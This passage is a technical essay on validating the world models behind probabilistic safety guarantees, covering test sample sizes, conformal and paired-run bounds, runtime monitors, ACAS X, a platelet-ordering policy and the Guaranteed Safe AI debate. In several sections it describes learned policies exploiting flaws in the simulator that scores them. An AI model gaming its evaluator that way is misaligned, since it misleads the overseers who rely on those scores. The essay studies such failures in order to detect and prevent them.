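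The number of trials limits all such comparisons. The 2025 study of soft objects used 16 to 27 episodes per policy version. A policy that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials may still fail up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence. Experiments of this size can distinguish a policy that usually works from one that usually doesn't, but they can't test a failure probability of 2.9%. An error of 7 percentage points, the low end of *DREAM*'s range, is more than twice that probability.

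How a policy was trained also matters. *X2Real* and *Interactive World Simulator* tested policies trained on real demonstrations, so those policies could not have learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Kadian and colleagues' robots trained in the simulator later used to score them, and the platelet network trained on the same MDP that produced its 2.9%. The high correlations reported in recent years are therefore a poor guide to how far the 2.9% could be from the real figure.

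## How an environment model can be validated

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about each one's failure rate by several percentage points. Validating a model for a safety probability therefore takes a stricter test than ranking, though the model need not be right about everything. The analyst has to show that the claimed event has nearly the same probability in the model as in the real system, over the claimed horizon and in the states that the deployed policy reaches.

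### Which errors matter

An exact formula shows which of the model's errors affect the result. Let x_k(s) be, as in the shop example, the model's probability of failing within k steps from state s. Let M(s, s′) and R(s, s′) be the transition probabilities of the model and of the real system under the same policy. If both have the same states, the real probability of failing within H steps minus the model's is

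Σ_t average of [ Σ_{s′} (R(s, s′) − M(s, s′)) · x_{H−t−1}(s′) ],

where t runs from 0 to H − 1 and the average is over the state s that the real system is in after t steps.

If the shop's orders really lead to an empty shelf with probability 0.15 instead of 0.1, as in the earlier example, each visit to "low" adds 0.05 to the risk. A shop that starts with good stock is in "low" after one step with probability 0.1 and after two steps with probability 0.11. Together, these visits add 0.21 × 0.05, or about one percentage point, raising the three-step risk from 2.1% to 3.2%.

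Even a large model error does not affect the computed safety probability if it is in a state the policy never reaches, or if it only shifts probability between equally dangerous next states. A model can therefore be accurate enough to check one policy but useless for another, or accurate enough to estimate the probability of stockouts but not of waste.

The formula counts visits by the real system under the deployed policy, and existing records may cover other states. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one corridor. The robot finds a shortcut with a high expected reward, which its model predicts to be safe because the data contain no forklift traffic there. The model would still agree very well with records from the main corridor. This is less of a problem for demand at a blood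 bank. Demand doesn't depend on the orders in Gross's model, so records made under any ordering rule can be used to test that part of the model.

### Testing transitions against fresh data

The most direct test compares the model's probabilities with observations not used to build the model or train the policy. For the platelet model, the test could go as follows.

1. Choose a quantity in the model, such as Thursday's average demand of 20 pools.
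2. Decide how large an error would matter, for instance by rerunning the checker with higher rates until the stockout probability becomes unacceptable.
3. Calculate how many observations it takes to detect an error of that size.
4. Collect them and compare.

Two choices determine the number of observations. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when the model is right, usually 5%. The power is the chance of detecting the error when it exists, usually 80%. For Poisson demand with a modelled mean of λ and a true mean of λ′, the number of days is about

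n = (1.96 √λ + 0.84 √λ′)² / (λ′ − λ)².

The bank needs about 40 Thursdays, or nine months, to detect a rise from 20 pools to 22. If demand rises by 10% on every day of the week, the bank can test the weekly total of 144 pools instead, which takes about six weeks.

These figures assume that the variance of demand in pools equals its mean. If the variance is four times the mean, as in Gross's model, every sample has to be four times as large.

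| Rise in demand | Thursdays, variance equal to mean | Weekly totals, variance equal to mean | Thursdays, variance four times mean | Weekly totals, variance four times mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160 | 22 | 640 | 89 |
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 160 | 22 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 42 | 6 |

Weekly totals are efficient for detecting a change only if all days change together. If demand rises by 10% on Thursdays alone, the weekly total rises by 2 pools in 144, and detecting that takes more than five years. The bank could instead test each day of the week separately, but seven tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 30% of the time when nothing has changed.

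A test may find no difference only because it had too little data. With 10 Thursdays, it would miss a 10% rise about 70% of the time. It is safer to set a tolerance in advance and accept the model only if a confidence interval for the true rate lies entirely within it. For a tolerance of 10% either way, that takes about 43 Thursdays at the same error rates, if the modelled rate is exactly right.

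Other assumptions need their own tests. The bank needs about 194 pairs of consecutive days to detect a correlation of 0.2 between one day's demand and the next's, after subtracting the weekday averages. By the rule of three, a bank that orders five times a week needs 60 weeks of punctual deliveries to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a late delivery is below 1%.

These tests cover only the quantities that somebody chose to test, in the period when the bank collected the data.

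### Bounding the gap with paired runs

An analyst can compare whole runs instead of testing the model's parts. The analyst pairs each real run with a simulated run that uses the same policy and starting conditions, and records how far apart the two outcomes are.

Conformal prediction uses such a list of differences to bound the next one. The analyst sorts the n differences from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. The next difference is at most this large with probability at least 1 − δ. With 19 pairs and δ = 5%, the position is 19, so the bound is the largest difference in the list. The method assumes that the new pair comes from the same source as the old ones, so that every order of the pairs is equally likely, but it assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

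The guarantee averages over all the sets of 19 pairs the analyst might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a bound that is too small. The analyst needs 59 pairs to say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of future differences fall below the largest one recorded. A smaller δ also requires more pairs. A δ of 2.9% needs at least 34, which would take more than nine years to collect if each is a 100-day run of one blood bank.

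*Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (2025) estimates how the discrepancy between simulated and real results varies across a population of scenarios, rather than only bounding one new outcome. An analyst can use the curve to find, for example, the discrepancy that 90% of scenarios stay below. The method treats the simulator as a black box and accounts for the error in estimating each scenario's real result from a limited number of observations. That 90% value doesn't limit the discrepancy in the remaining 10% of scenarios, which may include the dangerous ones.

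#### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

Prediction-powered inference combines a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions of them. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robot arms. They ran a policy many times in simulation, repeated a small random selection of the runs on the real robot, and estimated real performance as

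average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs.

If a policy averages 0.70 in simulation, and its real scores average 0.08 lower in paired real and simulated runs, the estimate of its real score is 0.62. Subtracting the difference removes the simulator's bias, and a confidence interval around the estimate accounts for the small number of pairs.

One of their policies had learned to put a tomato on a plate, and they measured how well it handled about 120 other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. With 60 paired objects and up to 700 further simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval for the average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Matching that width without the simulator would have taken over 25% more real trials. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.72 in that test. In a test of another policy, where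 the correlation was about −0.05, the simulator gave no benefit.

The formula for the variance of a difference explains the dependence on correlation. The correction term varies less than the real scores only if

r > (standard deviation of simulated scores) / (2 × standard deviation of real scores).

If the real and simulated scores are equally spread out, subtracting the simulated score reduces noise only when their correlation r exceeds 0.5. More simulated runs can't make up for a low correlation, because the real trials limit the precision. When Badithela and colleagues increased the simulated runs to 50,000 in a test with a moderate correlation, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000.

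The interval is valid if the paired objects and the extra simulated ones come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues took the extra objects from a different collection and filtered out shapes and categories with no real counterpart. If the extra objects are easier to pick up in some way that the filter misses, the correction doesn't remove the resulting bias.

This method estimates an average score, which is much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare failure. If a policy completes 60 paired trials with no failures in either the real or the simulated runs, the correction is zero, but at 95% confidence up to about 5% of real runs could still fail. A million further simulations without a failure would not lower that limit. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same kind of estimator to estimate average performance on precise manipulation tasks.

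#### A bound for every state

Paired runs can also give a margin of error for each state and action, which a designer can build into the controller. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) does this for the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator with random noise.

1. Choose sample states so that every possible state is within a small distance of one of them.
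2. For each sample state and each action, run one step of the simulator many times and average the results.
3. Compare the average with the mathematical model's prediction.
4. Fit a smooth function that lies above all these differences, and raise it to allow for sampling error and for the states between the samples.

The allowance for states in between relies on a known limit on how quickly the system's response changes from one state to the next, and the allowance for sampling error relies on a known limit on the noise variance.

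Sangeerth and colleagues first tested a controller from earlier work that had treated the simulator as noise-free. From one starting position, a simulated wheeled robot with this controller hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs. The margin measured without noise left a collision risk of about 4% from that position.

The proof of the paper's guarantee limits the chance of a sampling error for one state and action at a time, but the fitted function needs all the sampled averages to be accurate at once. If the tolerated error equals the standard deviation of the noise, the formula requires 20 simulator runs per state and action to keep the chance of error at 5%. To keep it at 5% across 1,000 combinations together, the same inequality would require about 20,000 runs each. The function also bounds only the average next state, so a single noisy step can exceed that bound. The method assumes that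 the detailed simulator closely matches reality, which a blood bank or an aircraft maker would still have to test.

### Conformance testing

Engineers often replace a detailed model with a simpler one, or a model with the finished product. Conformance testing checks whether the two behave similarly enough for results about one to carry over to the other. For stochastic systems, researchers have defined this similarity in at least two ways.

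In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020) define conformance by comparing the probabilities with which two systems satisfy the same specifications. They developed a statistical test for this and applied it to examples including the startup times of a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain. This definition is the closest to what a claim about a stockout probability needs, but testing it directly takes many runs of the real system.

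Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems can satisfy a specification equally often while behaving completely differently. They give both systems the same input, such as the same gust of wind, and measure the distance d between the two resulting paths. The systems conform if

P(d ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Qin and colleagues use conformal prediction to estimate from data the probability that the real system's path stays within a given distance of the model's. A safety result for the model then applies to the real system with a margin. Suppose a model of a taxiing aircraft stays within 7 metres of the centre line in 97% of runs, and the real aircraft's path stays within 1 metre of the model's in 99%. The real aircraft then stays within 8 metres of the centre line in at least 96% of runs, because the two chances of failure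 add up to at most 4%. The result depends on the distribution of inputs used in the test. They also define a stricter version that takes the worst case over all inputs, for situations where an attacker might choose them.

Comparing paths can be misleading when much of the randomness comes from inside the system. Qin and colleagues point out that two systems with the same distribution of outcomes can fail their test, because two independent random draws may be far apart. Two simulated blood banks with the same demand rates but independently drawn demand would have quite different stock levels most of the time, even though their stockout probabilities are equal.

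A bank can avoid this by treating demand as the shared input. It would feed last year's recorded demand and orders into the model and compare the predicted stock with the recorded stock each morning. Any difference would come from something the rest of the model omits or gets wrong, such as late deliveries, miscounts or staff who do not issue the oldest platelets first. The bank would still have to test the model's demand rates separately, because this comparison does not use them.

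### Monitoring the model while the policy runs

A model that passes all these tests can become wrong later, so the deployed system can check the model's assumptions as it operates and switch to a fallback, such as a human planner, when an assumption fails.

ModelPlex, an algorithm in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, derives runtime checks from a safety proof. The proof's model consists of a control program, which lists the permitted actions, and differential equations for the physical motion. ModelPlex converts the model into arithmetic formulas that a computer can evaluate at every step, and proves the conversion correct. A controller monitor checks whether the chosen action is on the control program's list. A model monitor checks whether the change just observed is consistent with the equations.

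*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses model monitors when the designer doesn't know which of several models is right. The agent starts with a finite set of models, each with its own safety proof, and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step it discards any model that is inconsistent with what it observed, which usually leaves more actions available. Some versions of the method also favour actions whose results would distinguish between the remaining models.

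They proved that the agent never reaches an unsafe state if one of the starting models is accurate. In simulated cruise control, where an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration, their method had 204 fewer crashes over 1,000 training episodes than an earlier method. Applying the theorem still requires someone to establish that the starting set contains an accurate model. The method discards wrong models but can't add a missing one, although if it discarded every model, that would show that none of them was right.

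A monitor of this kind detects only events that are impossible under the model, and very few events are impossible under a probabilistic model. In the platelet model, any demand from 0 to 20 units is possible on any day. The monitor would detect a demand of 21, or a morning when the previous day's order was missing from the shelf, but it would not detect a rise in average demand if daily demand never exceeded 20.

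Detecting a change in probabilities requires a statistical alarm, and setting it to detect changes sooner also produces more false alarms. Suppose a bank raises an alarm when weekly demand exceeds 168 pools, two standard deviations above the expected 144 for Poisson demand. It would get a false alarm about once every 44 weeks and take four or five weeks on average to detect a 10% rise. With a limit of 180 pools, it would get a false alarm about once in 14 years but take about 23 weeks to detect the rise. Adding up evidence over several weeks improves both figures but doesn't remove the trade-off.

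Some monitors observe a component instead of the environment. Păsăreanu and colleagues' taxiing monitor uses only the network's position estimates, because the aircraft may have no access to its true position. This makes it stricter than a monitor with access to the true position, so it aborts more often. It takes little compute to run, though, and needed only 301 states even when the network could give 303 different estimates.

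Delgrange goes further and proposes that an agent continually measure the error of its learned model and feed the result back to the model checker. If the safety margin became too small, the system would collect more data or reject a change to its policy. This is a research agenda, and the monitor it describes has not been tested. Delgrange writes that current estimates of such errors tend to be conservative and often assume that the data distribution stays fixed.

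#### Why an alarm can come too late

A model monitor compares the current state with the previous one, so it can raise an alarm only after the unexpected event has happened. If Wednesday's average demand suddenly doubles to 16 units, a bank with 13 units in stock has about a 73% chance of running short that day, and the count that triggers the alarm also records the shortage.

An early alarm helps only if the fallback can still prevent the failure. The bank can't order at weekends, so an alarm on Saturday comes too late to prevent a shortage on Sunday. An alarm set at 5 units of stock would also give no warning of about half of the modelled stockouts.

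Designers set the alarm to go off early enough that a safe action still exists. To find that point, they need a model of what can happen between the alarm and the fallback taking effect. If the alarm means that the original model has failed, they need another, more cautious model, and they have to validate that one as well.

### Whether validation costs as much as testing the policy

A sceptic can argue that an analyst who has to collect real data anyway could instead run the policy and count its failures, which needs no model, label or assumption about demand.

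When failures are common and tasks are short, real trials estimate the failure rate better than any simulator. For example, if a robot takes one minute to pick up an object and fails 3% of the time, a few days of trials will record enough failures for a good estimate.

Direct testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered the target for critical aircraft systems of at most one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

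Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) with a Bayesian argument, which updates a prior belief with evidence. Suppose the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and the system then runs for T hours without failing. The probability that it survives another t hours is

T / (T + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of surviving the next million is about one in a thousand. A tester who wants to claim much higher reliability needs strong evidence from outside the test.

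A model can supply that evidence because the analyst can test its parts separately. A bank would need to observe about 600 periods of 100 days, or 160 years, to distinguish a stockout probability of 5% from one of 2.9%. Testing the demand rates to within 10% takes weeks or months, since every day provides an observation of demand, while a stockout happens only once in several years. The checker then calculates the stockout probability from the daily demand rates.

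The bank can also reuse the demand model, because the tested demand rates apply to any ordering policy as long as patients and hospitals don't react to the change of policy. A direct test applies to only one policy, so a retrained network would have to be tested again from scratch. The bank can also use the model to compare policies before any of them orders platelets for real patients.

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this kind of argument. Its main example is a car that brakes automatically, using the median of three distance measurements. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, the radar and laser are both accurate, so the median is too, whatever the third sensor reports. The engineers can prove this and use all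 their test runs on the remaining conditions. Vin and colleagues report stronger guarantees than from testing the whole system with the same amount of computation. A change to one component requires new tests only for that component.

Suppose the makers' guarantees cover 90% of driving situations. A thousand test runs of the whole system without a failure put its failure probability below about 0.3%. If the thousand runs are all done in the uncovered 10% instead, again without a failure, they put the failure probability there below about 0.3%, and the overall probability below about 0.03%. But the second result depends on the makers' guarantees and on the figure of 90%, neither of which the tests check.

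Butler and Finelli saw a deeper problem with combining test results for separate parts, which is that the parts may not fail independently. Suppose a system fails only if two components fail in the same hour, and each fails in one hour out of 10,000. A few years of testing, or a few months with ten copies of each, can establish those rates. If the components fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of each component's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the system fails about once in a million hours. To rule out such a shared cause by observation alone, a tester needs about three million hours without a joint failure. Assuming independence therefore reduces the testing needed only if evidence other than testing supports it, such as separate power supplies or different physical principles.

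The probability of 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the best possible platelet policy would need this kind of evidence, because it depends on demand being independent from day to day.

### ACAS X

The aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X uses a policy derived from a model of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to replace TCAS, which airliners have carried since the 1980s to warn pilots of possible collisions and tell them to climb or descend. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the new system was meant to reduce both collision risk and unnecessary alerts. After ACAS X was tested, RTCA, a US body that writes aviation standards, accepted it as an official standard on 20 September 2018.

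*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how ACAS X starts from an MDP. The state includes the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time until they are closest. The actions are the advisories the system can give the pilot. Designers compute the best advisory for each state in advance and store the results in a table. In flight, the sensors give only an uncertain position, and the system accounts for that uncertainty when it looks up an advisory. The policy used in flight therefore consists of the table, the sensors and the lookup rule, and checking the table with exact states would cover only part of it.

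The MDP makes strong simplifications. It models the other aircraft's path as random and gives the pilot a fixed chance of responding in each second, so the delay follows a geometric distribution. The fixed chance keeps the state small, because the model has to record only whether the pilot has responded, not how long ago the advisory came. If the chance is one in five per second, the average delay is five seconds, and about 3.5% of pilots have still not responded after fifteen seconds.

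A geometric delay models pilots who respond slowly to an instruction but not pilots who do the opposite of it. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, although both crews had received TCAS instructions. One crew followed its TCAS instruction to descend. The other crew's TCAS instruction was to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend.

Developers tested ACAS X on millions of encounters generated by models separate from the MDP used to optimise it. Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built these statistical encounter models from US radar recordings. The models generate realistic pairs of flight paths, including turns and speed changes that the MDP leaves out. Because the optimiser never saw them, ACAS X can't do well in these tests by exploiting quirks of its own MDP. The encounter models also have limits, since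 they describe the airspace at the time of the recordings.

*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), by Christian von Essen and Dimitra Giannakopoulou, also applied probabilistic model checking. They found that existing tools had shortcomings for this kind of model and built their own, VeriCA, which can both compute the advisory logic from a probabilistic model and check the logic's properties.

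Other checks looked for specific weaknesses. *Adaptive Stress Testing* used reinforcement learning to search a simulator for the most likely ways a near mid-air collision could still happen with prototypes of ACAS X. This helped developers improve the design and understand the remaining risk, but failing to find a collision doesn't prove that none is possible. Proofs can cover every path within their assumptions. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), previous work had covered an intruder that flies at constant horizontal and vertical speed. The 2021 paper treats the encounter as a game in which the intruder can also manoeuvre.

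The Federal Aviation Administration flew a prototype in 2013, and NASA tested a version for drones on its Ikhana aircraft the following year. Flight tests of this size can't measure the collision risk. Even 300 staged encounters without a near miss would show only that the risk per encounter is below about 1%. But the tests can check the models' assumptions about things such as sensor errors and pilots' delays. If delays average five seconds and follow the geometric distribution, 77 advisories are enough to measure the average to within a second. However, pilots in a test expect an advisory, so their delays are probably shorter than those of an airline crew who may never have received one.

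## When the number is read as a real-world guarantee

ACAS X became an aviation standard after its developers tested it on millions of encounters from separately built models. Gross reports no comparable tests of the platelet policy, yet writes in the abstract that the policy "achieves a 2.9% stockout probability", which reads like a measured rate.

A reader can go wrong by shortening "In Gross's model, the policy empties the shelf within 200 steps with probability 0.029" to "the policy empties the shelf with probability 0.029", which drops both the model and the time limit. Even a reader who keeps the whole sentence can misread the terms "exact" and "formal guarantee". In model checking, "exact" means that the program accounted for every path through the model instead of sampling some of them, and a "formal guarantee" is a result that follows from the model by proof. Both terms describe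 only how the number was calculated from the model, not how the model of the blood bank was built.

The two readings differ in what would prove them wrong. If a bank used this policy and ran out five times in its first year, the statement about the model would still be true, but the statement about the bank would no longer be believable.

### Claims and caveats in the same paper

Gross's platelet and sepsis papers, both from 2026, state their limits openly, but some pages away from the claims.

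| Paper | Claim | Caveat elsewhere in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gross on platelets | "PCTL-verified safety guarantees" | Policies "may not directly transfer to other hospitals or regions" |
| Gross on platelets | "managers could verify that it meets safety requirements" | The cut-off in demand "slightly distorts the tail" |
| Gross on sepsis | "providing exact probabilities", in contrast to statistical estimates | Policies "may not directly transfer to real clinical settings" |
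| Gross on sepsis | "hard bounds on what any policy can achieve" | The data reflect "historical treatment practices from 2001–2012" |
| Gross on sepsis | "at least 5.04% of patients die without ever entering a high-SOFA state" | "medical interpretation is outside our domain of expertise" |

Most of the claims would be accurate with the words "in the model" added. The first caveat is too narrow because it warns only about other hospitals, so a reader could infer that the 2.9% holds for the Dutch bank behind the model. The paper compares nothing with that bank's records either, and its demand pattern comes from a study published in 2007.

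The "hard bounds" apply only to policies that choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses and base the choice solely on the patient's cluster. A doctor who gives antibiotics sooner, or who treats two patients in the same cluster differently, follows a policy that isn't in the model, so that doctor's patients could do better than the "best achievable" survival of 0.8751.

Labels can also overstate what was measured. Gross marks a state as "high_sofa" if its SOFA score, a measure of organ failure, is in the top quarter. One table then describes survival without entering such a state as survival with "no severe organ failure", although the threshold is a percentile and not a medical criterion. The finding that no policy can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.4428 depends on that threshold.

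Specialists in model checking will easily read "verified" as "verified in the model", just as engineers supply the assumptions when a colleague reports that a beam carries ten tonnes. This shorthand can mislead people outside the field. A blood bank manager may have read only the abstract. A regulator with a 5% limit on stockouts may accept a passed check of P≤0.05 as evidence of compliance, although the limit applies to the bank and the check applies to the MDP. A journalist is likely to shorten the wording further, and the condition is the easiest part to cut.

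This mistake is a plausible danger, but none of the works discussed here documents an operator, regulator or journalist making it.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want proofs relative to a model to become the main safeguard for powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of such approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to do so.

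So the condition is part of the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues also require the model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them, which means allowing everything that could really happen and more.

The platelet check has the three parts (Gross's MDP, the stockout query and Storm), but it doesn't meet the definition. The MDP leaves out holidays, late deliveries and recalls, which an over-approximation would have to allow for. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation, whereas Gross's 5% limit only illustrates the syntax.

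They rank world models on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- At level 0 there is no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature.
- At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models.
- At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a sound abstraction of physical laws.
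- Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world.

Gross's platelet model is short enough for a blood bank's staff to audit in full. That audit would put it at level 3, but the paper doesn't report one.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model, and they give three answers. The first is that the model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a property proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is the coupling bound again. For the platelet policy, the model already accounts for a 2.9% stockout probability, so keeping the total under 5% requires a daily error below about 0.0002. That means estimating Tuesday's demand rate to within roughly 0.02%, for which a bank would need more than three million Tuesdays of records.

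Their second answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate models are possible. This inference is weak, because carrying out a plan requires accurate predictions only along the chosen path, while a safety proof requires them along every path that could lead to harm.

The third answer is the best. Any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write down a model, but the model may still be wrong.

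### The critics and the replies

In a later post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, identifies Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limitations of formal verification for AI safety and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

The case against this reading starts from Fetzer and Smith's point in the 1980s that a proof covers symbols, while the machine acts on the world. For example, NASA engineers used exhaustive checking to look for design errors in the navigation computer of the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not establish whether the spacecraft would land. Drones and DNA synthesis machines don't come with proofs of safe physical behaviour either. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so their absence suggests that nobody knows how to produce them.

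The gap is widest in biology. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of its effects in a human body. A leading simulation from 2022 covered one stripped-down cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has some 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds calls the requirement "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown.

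The hardest objection to answer concerns over-approximation, which here means using a model that allows everything people might do. The worst case in such a model is usually so bad that the bound is useless. In the platelet model, a small example, a checker that may cancel any delivery empties the shelf with probability 1. But a model that allows less may exclude what really happens. One commenter on Ammann's post calls the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible", and another asks how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology.

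Agustin Martinez Suñe replies that the critics demand too much, because the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of 0%. The specification may itself contain probabilities of harm. This is a fair correction, and the 2024 definition supports it. But the over-approximation problem remains, because a 1% bound, like a 0% bound, requires a model that covers the relevant events.

The proposal's guarantee is conditional on its model's assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that these may hold only part of the time, so people should be able to audit or monitor the model at run time. Monitoring checks the assumptions that the proof takes for granted. This is a good answer to the commenter who used the word "risible", who also argues that monitoring a system as it runs would be pointless if one really had a guarantee.

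The two sides disagree less about modelling people than their tone suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest leaving human choices unspecified in the model, as Junges and colleagues did for the pedestrian, and accepting weaker models of social effects than of sensors. Whether the resulting bounds would be tight enough to use is an empirical question, and the proposal offers no worked example that settles it for systems that deal with people. The prospects are much better for a blood bank, where platelets age at a fixed rate and the shelf has a fixed size.

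*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that write programs for robots, laboratories and industrial controllers. Simulators and formal checks often replace physical trials in this work, but Li and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether a pass in the simulator carries over to the machine. They call trustworthy evidence about what a program does "increasingly a limiting factor". They also cite an analysis of failed robot runs in which about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A more accurate simulator would not have helped in those runs, because the label was at fault.

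### Uses that survive an imperfect model

A model that can't support a guarantee can still help find failures. If the checker finds a route from a normal Monday to an empty shelf, a planner can check whether each step could happen at the bank. The route is still useful even if its probability is wrong by a factor of ten, and if it turns out to be unrealistic, the planner loses only the time spent reading it. Showing that no such route exists requires the whole model to be right.

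Some findings don't depend on the probabilities. According to Gross, the platelet network never selects seven of its 31 order sizes (six, according to the paper's discussion). Different positive demand rates can't change that, because the same states stay reachable.

Disconnecting the input for pending orders changed neither the stockout probability nor the probability of a full shelf, and Gross concludes that the network infers what it needs from the stock. A simpler explanation is that every order in the model arrives before the next one goes out, so no order is ever pending when the network decides. At a bank with late deliveries, that input would matter, and the network has had no chance to learn what it means. Before installation, the bank would need to know whether its deliveries can run late.

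The model is also useful for testing changes. Stockout probability rose elevenfold after Gross disconnected the freshest stock count, which is a reason to reject that change whatever the true demand rates are. Replacing orders of 14 units with orders of 6 lowered the probability by 0.0003, which is far too small to count as an improvement. That result shows only that nothing in the model makes the smaller orders harmful.

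#### Ranking policies with a wrong model

Comparing policies falls between these uses and a guarantee. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) starts from the fact that the error in a comparison is the difference between the errors in the two policies' scores, so an error that shifts every policy's score equally cancels out.

Their bound makes this precise for policies scored by total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose the model's error at each step follows some pattern that both policies share, to within ε₁ for one policy and ε₂ for the other. Let s be the spread of the shared error, from its lowest to its highest value, and let d be the total variation distance between the situations that the two policies visit. Then the model misjudges the gap between them by at most

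(ε₁ + ε₂ + s × d) / (1 − γ).

If the predicted gap between two policies is larger than the bound on its error, the policy that is better in the model is also better in reality. With γ = 0.99, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.0001, a shared error between 0 and 0.01, and policies that differ in 5% of the situations they visit, the bound is 0.07. Treating the two errors as unrelated gives a bound of about 2.

In the platelet case, an error in the Tuesday demand rate would largely cancel out in a comparison of two policies that keep similar stocks. It would cancel much less in a comparison of a policy that keeps the shelf full with one that keeps it low, because extra demand hurts the low-stock policy more.

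Ariq and Ahmad tested the idea on two simulated robots, a running cheetah and a walker, with 45 policies for each. They fitted a model to 500,000 recorded transitions, scored each policy with 128 runs inside the model, and compared the scores with 50 runs in the simulator that served as the real environment. The model's scores put about 2% of the 990 pairs of policies in the wrong order for the cheetah and about 10% for the walker (Kendall's τ of 0.962 and 0.800).

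The result comes with conditions:

- The policies had trained in the simulator, not in the learned model. After Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per robot for 500 more steps against the model, it got 30% of the comparisons wrong for the cheetah and 20% for the walker. One policy's real score fell from 328.8 to 150.0, while its score in the model rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.
- A good overall ranking doesn't ensure a good winner. For the walker, the loss from picking the model's favourite grew as the pool grew from 8 policies to 32, as the optimiser's curse would predict.
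- A few real runs were not enough to certify the choice. With the largest budget, 64 real episodes, the statistical test settled 13.2% of decisions for the cheetah and none for the walker.
- Both tasks measure average performance over 500 steps, not the probability of a rare failure, and neither involves a physical robot.

The first condition is the one that matters for the platelet network, which was trained on the same MDP used to evaluate it. Comparing the network with the bank's existing ordering rule on that MDP would favour the network, because only the network could have learned to exploit the model's simplifications.

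#### When to act on a comparison

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, propose a rule for when an agent should trust a comparison made in a learned model. It adopts the new behaviour only if

predicted advantage − bound on the model's error − estimation error > 0.

An operator should switch to a learned policy only if the policy's predicted advantage is larger than the model's possible error on that advantage. Otherwise it should keep its current policy and, if the advantage looks real but the model is too uncertain, gather evidence about the model. Suppose a bank's present rule has a modelled stockout probability of 5%, against 2.9% for the network. If the model's error on that 2.1-point difference could be 3 points, the bank should keep its rule and test the model. Keeping the rule doesn't mean that the network is worse, and if tests bring the error below 1 point, the bank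 can switch.

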